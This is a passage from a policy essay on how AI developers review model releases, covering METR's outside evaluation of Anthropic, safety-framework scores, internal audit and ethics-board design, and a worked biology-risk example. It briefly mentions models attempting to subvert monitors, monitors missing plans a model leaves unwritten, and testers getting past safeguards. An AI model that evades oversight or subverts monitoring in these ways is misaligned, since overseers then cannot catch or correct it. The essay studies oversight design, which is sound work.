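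Readers also had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. METR was free to give its main conclusions, state that the cuts were extensive and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Like a committee of non-specialists, the public has an expert's verdict but few of the expert's reasons.

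### Few, close to the companies and not expert in everything

Six people cannot follow everything that happens at a company the size of Anthropic. Even the three who investigated a single incident at OpenAI could not read all their material themselves. Money may not be the main obstacle, since METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Finding people who know how frontier models fail, can handle secrets and don't already work for a developer takes longer than raising money.

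The field is small, and many people with the relevant expertise know each other. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR staff would have to step aside if they were accountants auditing a client. METR also has a tie to OpenAI's SSC, which will read its work. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on the committee, though his knowledge of the field should help the committee understand METR's findings.

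METR's published disagreements with Anthropic count against the charge that it is merely a friendly reviewer. But both sides considered the danger low at the time, and little depended on the outcome. A dispute that could stop an Anthropic launch would be a harder test of METR's independence. The investigators at OpenAI had already admitted to being somewhat cautious in their drafting, even though they took no fee.

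Payment creates another conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, so it may be less vulnerable to pressure than a small specialist firm, but it still has a commercial reason to want more work from Anthropic. Nonprofits that refuse payment avoid this problem but still depend on the company for access.

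Outsiders can also lack the expertise that the internal body lacks. OpenAI's first four embedded assessors are all studying alignment, monitoring or the internal workings of models, which are close to the strengths of Kolter and Christiano. The SSC's apparent gap is in biology, which none of the four assessments covers. Anthropic's work with SecureBio is better suited to that need. Only people with government clearances can fill the gap on nuclear weapons. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

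An evaluator can create risks, as the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5 did. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. The risk of such attacks is one argument for embedding evaluators in the company, because the most valuable secrets can then stay on the company's machines.

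### Why the decision returns to the company

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fits METR's access at Anthropic much better than it fits METR's authority. A resident bank examiner works for a public agency that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. A METR evaluator who finds an unsafe practice at Anthropic can tell the company and then the public. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any power METR has there.

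The same applies at OpenAI. If Apollo concludes that the company's monitors would miss a model's attempts at subversion, the SAG, the chief executive and perhaps the SSC still have to understand the finding and decide whether it is serious enough to act on. Better evidence makes that judgment easier, but a committee that lacks the power to stop a launch on its own specialists' advice may also be unable to stop one on Apollo's.

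There are decent reasons not to give outsiders a veto. Nobody elected METR, and its staff wouldn't have to answer for the consequences of a mistaken veto. Evaluators can still influence a company by publishing, or by leaving and explaining why. The threat to leave is powerful, but carrying it out would end the access that made the evaluators useful, as the resignations from Axon's ethics board did.

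A regulator with powers like the European Commission's, and not just California's, could turn outside evaluators' findings into orders. Charnock and colleagues want serious concerns to reach a suitable government body when a company's own oversight fails to resolve them. That body would need the legal power to make the company stop and enough technical staff to tell whether the evaluators were right.

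## How could internal review be redesigned?

Even with outside evaluators, the company still makes the decision, so how it organises its own review matters a great deal. Many companies could improve their reviews by copying one another.

### What companies have promised so far

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI developers. The researchers all work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They drew 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, marked each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and weighted the marks by importance. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something. One of the four equally weighted groups of criteria covers governance, including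 who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits it.

Scores were low, with Anthropic first at 34% overall, OpenAI at 33%, and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from any of the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%. On governance alone it would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest gap in any group of criteria. Stelling and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because AI companies can borrow risk committees and audits that other industries worked out long ago, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If so, a company could fix much of its governance without waiting for better science.

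| Commitment in the framework | OpenAI | Anthropic | Highest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee that advises on risk | 90% | 10% | 90% (OpenAI) |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Function that challenges management | 50% | 25% | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) |
| Board committee on risk | 90% | 25% | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 90% (G42) |
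| Outsiders repeat the capability tests | 25% | 50% | 50% (Anthropic) |
| No interference with outsiders' findings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An arrangement can earn a high mark and still have a serious weakness. OpenAI earned 90% for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), although the chief executive can decide without it. That weakness shows up only in OpenAI's lower mark for challenging management. A company may also do more or less than it promises. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, wrote its framework with help from SaferAI, so its good marks deserve some caution, though the researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for every mark.

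Several frameworks have changed, and not always for the better. During the study, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and Google DeepMind replaced the names of its three review councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Neither gave a clear justification. In February 2026, too late to affect its marks, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, but explained its reasons at length. OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May and was rewriting its older framework by August, so the marks for both leading companies are out of date. Some practice also goes further than the frameworks. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic gives up any veto over METR's reports, which is much more than the zero in the table's last row suggests.

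### An auditor who answers to the board

OpenAI's most obvious gap is the lack of an internal audit function, which would check the company's risk management and report to the board, not to the managers it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company could build one. The function's head, the chief audit executive, proposes a plan of audits, and the board approves it. If the auditors found that the chief executive had ignored the SAG, they would report this directly to the board. In 2022, OpenAI's directors had no such source and relied on Sam Altman to tell them what the joint safety board had approved.

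Internal audit therefore mainly improves access. It also has some independence, because its staff do not report to the people who build or launch the product. It has no authority over a release, but directors who receive an unfavorable audit may use their own authority to intervene.

Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them, or the way the company makes decisions. An audit of a model might check whether the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do, and whether its filters withstand attacks. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a launch, and goes out of date as people find new attacks. An audit of systems checks whether monitoring, access controls and incident response work in daily use. Such an audit of OpenAI's hacking tests would have been useful before July 2026.

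Governance audits are the cheapest kind, since auditors mostly read documents and interview people. But they can mislead if nobody also checks the technology. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, yet it left known software flaws unrepaired, and attackers exploited them in 2017. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking whether any release went ahead despite documented, unresolved safety concerns. An auditor can do this without knowing biology, but only if someone wrote the concerns down.

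Audits are also infrequent and slow. High-risk subjects usually get one a year, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. That is about half the typical interval between major model releases, which Gomez and colleagues put at roughly 110 days. An auditor is therefore better placed to examine the last few reviews than to approve the next launch. More frequent audits would take up the time of the safety staff who run the tests.

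The company could employ the auditors, hire a firm, or combine the two. Its own auditors would know how it works and could handle secrets on its computers, but outsiders may doubt their independence. The best candidates may also have built the controls they would be checking, so they would need a cooling-off period first. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, which would have to share sensitive material with it. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues consider a mixed arrangement the most flexible, with an internal chief audit executive who brings in specialists for particular audits. This arrangement takes more coordination, and it must be clear who is responsible for each finding.

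Protecting secrets is harder, because an auditor who sees everything could leak something dangerous. Gomez and colleagues propose tiers of access. Generalists would read policies and governance documents on the company's ordinary systems. Technical specialists would examine test records, or the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), in a "clean room" with no outside network and no way to copy anything out. The company would log what they did there. It could also limit how long they had access and how many questions they could ask a model, as OpenAI did when Apollo Research studied the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini.

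These restrictions slow audits and may prevent some altogether. An auditor who cannot see enough should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what was missing, so that the directors know what nobody has checked.

### Who sits on the committee, and on what terms

An auditor can report that a committee lacks a biologist, but the company still has to find one and give that person some influence. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) contains many ideas for doing this. It covers boards that promote ethical behaviour in general, but one of the jobs it discusses is overseeing model releases. Its ideas include temporary votes for outside experts, protection against removal, independent funding, and the power to commission outside tests. Written dissents and a rule against release without an expert's signature go further than the paper's proposals.

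| Rule | Test it repairs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist's seat for each area of risk | Competence | Time of scarce experts | Colleagues may defer to one person's opinion |
| A budget for commissioning tests | Access | Money and delay | No use if the launch date leaves no time for tests |
| Written dissents that go to the board unedited | Access | Legal exposure | Executives can read them and carry on |
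| Protected tenure | Independence | Poor reviewers are hard to remove | The company can still reduce their staff or pay |
| No release until the required specialist signs | Authority | Delays to harmless models | The company may choose an easygoing specialist |

At OpenAI, specialist seats would mean at least one reviewer for biology and chemistry, one for cybersecurity, and one for automated AI research. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board can give outsiders a vote on a single issue. A visiting virologist with such a vote would have more influence than the specialists invited to American ethics boards, who may speak but not vote. This arrangement would also cost less than a full-time appointment, though a visitor would know less about how the company ran its tests.

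If a committee has only one specialist, its decision depends heavily on who that person is. In the 2021 study of dual-use reviewers, a quarter objected to one project. If the same share of all qualified experts would object to a model, a committee with one randomly chosen specialist would have a 25% chance of hearing the objection, and a committee with two would have a 44% chance. A second specialist would also make it harder for the company to get the answer it wanted by choosing someone likely to give it.

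A review committee with its own budget could pay for tests to fill gaps in the evidence that staff send it. The SAG can already ask for more tests, but the staff who would run them may be busy with a launch. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company could use direct funding as leverage over its board. They prefer an arrangement like the one for Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over Facebook and Instagram posts and had a budget of $20 million a year. Meta pays a trust several years in advance, so it cannot easily punish the board for an unwelcome decision.

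A rule protecting written dissents would have been useful at Google in 2023, when a manager allegedly removed two reviewers' advice to block Bard. She could have added her own view but not deleted theirs. Lawyers may dislike such a rule, because a document predicting a disaster would be damaging in court if the disaster happened. Reviewers who know this may write less frankly, or not at all.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company be able to remove board members only by a special majority and for special reasons, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and not for the substance of their decisions. SAG members, by contrast, depend on OpenAI's Leadership for reappointment every year. Protection from removal isn't enough for a member who is also an employee, because the company might still dismiss them from their job. An outside member with a fixed fee and a three-year term would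 be safer, but would know fewer people in the company.

The signature rule, under which no model can be released until a named specialist has signed, makes waiting the default when a committee cannot decide. Schuett and colleagues caution that a board may be unable to adopt a decision if it requires too large a majority or too many members present. In an advisory system, the chief executive can then launch the model without advice. Waiting suits a danger such as a pathogen, where a mistake could be irreversible, but it would be excessive for every minor update. The rule also needs an exception for a specialist who is ill, unreasonable or wrong. The company could ask a second specialist, or let the board overrule the first in writing.

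### A veto or a written answer

A company that doesn't want to give one specialist this much power could give the whole committee a veto. Schuett and colleagues think binding decisions would make a board more effective but expect many companies to resist them. They also doubt that an internal board's decisions can be legally binding, since the company controls the board and can disband it. A separate organisation could bind the company through a contract, as Meta's Oversight Board does for decisions about posts. Even then, the company could break the contract and pay damages, which might cost less than delaying a valuable model.

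Legislation since 2023 has made companies' internal promises somewhat more binding. If a large developer wrote a veto into its safety framework, California's SB 53 would require the developer to respect it. The developer could still remove the veto and explain the change after the launch, though removing it in the middle of a dispute would be embarrassing.

Another option is to let executives overrule the committee if they answer its objections in writing before the release. This does less than a veto to fix the authority problem, but it is easy to adopt and leaves someone accountable. An executive who had to write "I accept this risk because..." under a biologist's objection might think harder about the risk. But a determined executive can always write something, and the company's lawyers would soon learn to produce answers that are hard to fault.

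A company could sensibly use both vetoes and written answers. A veto makes most sense where a mistake cannot be undone, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Written answers may be enough for a release that the company can withdraw within minutes. Schuett and colleagues describe a compromise in which the company's directors can overrule the reviewers only with the same voting majority that the reviewers achieved. A unanimous decision would then be very hard to overrule, and a narrow one less so.

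Either rule works better if the directors hear directly from the reviewers. The SAG could send its recommendation and any dissents to the chief executive and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) at the same time. Schuett and colleagues favour such a direct channel but add that it helps only if the directors understand risk and are willing to act. The SSC seems well suited to this role for loss-of-control risks, but less so for biological risks.

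The company could also promise to notify a regulator whenever executives overrule a reviewer. The EU's AI Office could use its powers in response, but the California office that receives companies' risk summaries cannot block a deployment. However, committee members may soften an objection if they know it will start an official inquiry.

### Robinson's call for nuclear-style safeguards

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, thinks the company needs a more general change in how it operates. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). His account supports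 the view that OpenAI's problem is less a lack of able people than the conditions they work in.

His remedy is to copy nuclear power and aviation. He wants model releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*), so that "the occasional and inevitable human error" does not lead to disaster (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). In July 2026, OpenAI staff restarted a dangerous test without knowing about an earlier warning. With more layers, a second person might have had to check past alerts before the restart, and a monitor might have stopped the agents even if both people had missed the warning.

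Layers, like repeated tests, help most if they fail for different reasons. Two AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning could easily both miss a plan the model did not write down. Schuett and colleagues also warn that an extra review can make other teams less careful, because those teams expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

A company that spent months on this planning before each release would fall behind rivals that did not, and might then have less influence over how the industry behaves. Nuclear engineers also have a settled understanding of how a reactor fails, which AI developers lack for their models. That is a reason to be more careful, but it also makes nuclear procedures harder to copy, because nobody knows exactly which failures the layers must stop.

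OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Constantin also reported that, in the same week, the company shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety tests. OpenAI was evidently able to stop a launch under its existing arrangements when the result was clear, but an uncertain result is a harder test of those arrangements.

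### One uncertain result, two committees

Imagine that a company plans to launch a model in three weeks. In a small laboratory trial, six of 30 novices with the model complete a difficult biology task, compared with three of 30 who have only the internet. The model seems to double the success rate, but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 times the internet-only rate, which would mean the model got in the way, to 7.3 times. Skilled testers take several hours to get past the model's safeguards.

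One version of the company has an advisory committee much like the SAG. The other version's committee has specialist seats, a budget, unedited dissents, protected tenure and the signature rule.

| Stage | Advisory committee | Redesigned committee |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Summary by the team that ran the trial | The same summary, the full results and the auditor's last report on that team |
| Expertise | Consults a biologist, who has no vote | Two biologists vote, one of them from outside |
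| Capability threshold | Cannot rule out that the model is over it | Cannot rule out that the model is over it |
| Safeguards | Most members think an amateur would give up | One biologist disagrees and refuses to sign |
| Further tests | Would like a larger trial but has no time | Pays for a larger trial |
| Decision | Recommends release, and the chief executive agrees | Only vetted laboratories get the model for now |

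The two committees agree about what the trial shows but disagree about the safeguards. The dissenting biologist argues that someone making a pathogen may need only a few good answers, so monitors could react too late. The advisory committee's biologist might have made the same objection, but there it is one consideration among many. Even if that biologist had persuaded the whole committee, the chief executive could still have launched the model on time.

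The redesigned committee can be cautious and still not get an answer. Suppose the larger trial has 300 people, and 21 of 150 succeed with the model against 15 of 150 without it. The model seems to improve a novice's chances 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.75 to 2.6. After months of work, the committee still cannot rule out a doubling. The company would do better to spend that time strengthening its safeguards until the biologist is willing to sign. For instance, it could refuse to help with laboratory problems unless it has checked the user's identity.

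No trial can supply the figures needed to decide whether the delay is worthwhile. Suppose the delay costs the company $1 billion in sales, and an attack would cause $200 billion in damage. Leaving aside the benefits that users lose in the meantime, society gains from waiting if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 0.5 percentage points. But the company bears the whole cost of the delay and probably only a small part of the damage. If it expected to pay for a tenth of the damage, waiting would have to lower the chance by five percentage points for the company to break even. Between those two figures, an executive thinking only of the company would launch when a reviewer thinking of the public would wait. The biologist's tenure and signature matter most in that range, because more expertise would not remove the conflict of interest.

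The redesigned committee could still get it wrong. If the novices had used a version of the model that refused many of their questions, both committees might have seen a reassuring result and approved the launch. The biologists might not notice that the testers had set up the model incorrectly, because catching that mistake would take expertise in testing AI models rather than in biology.
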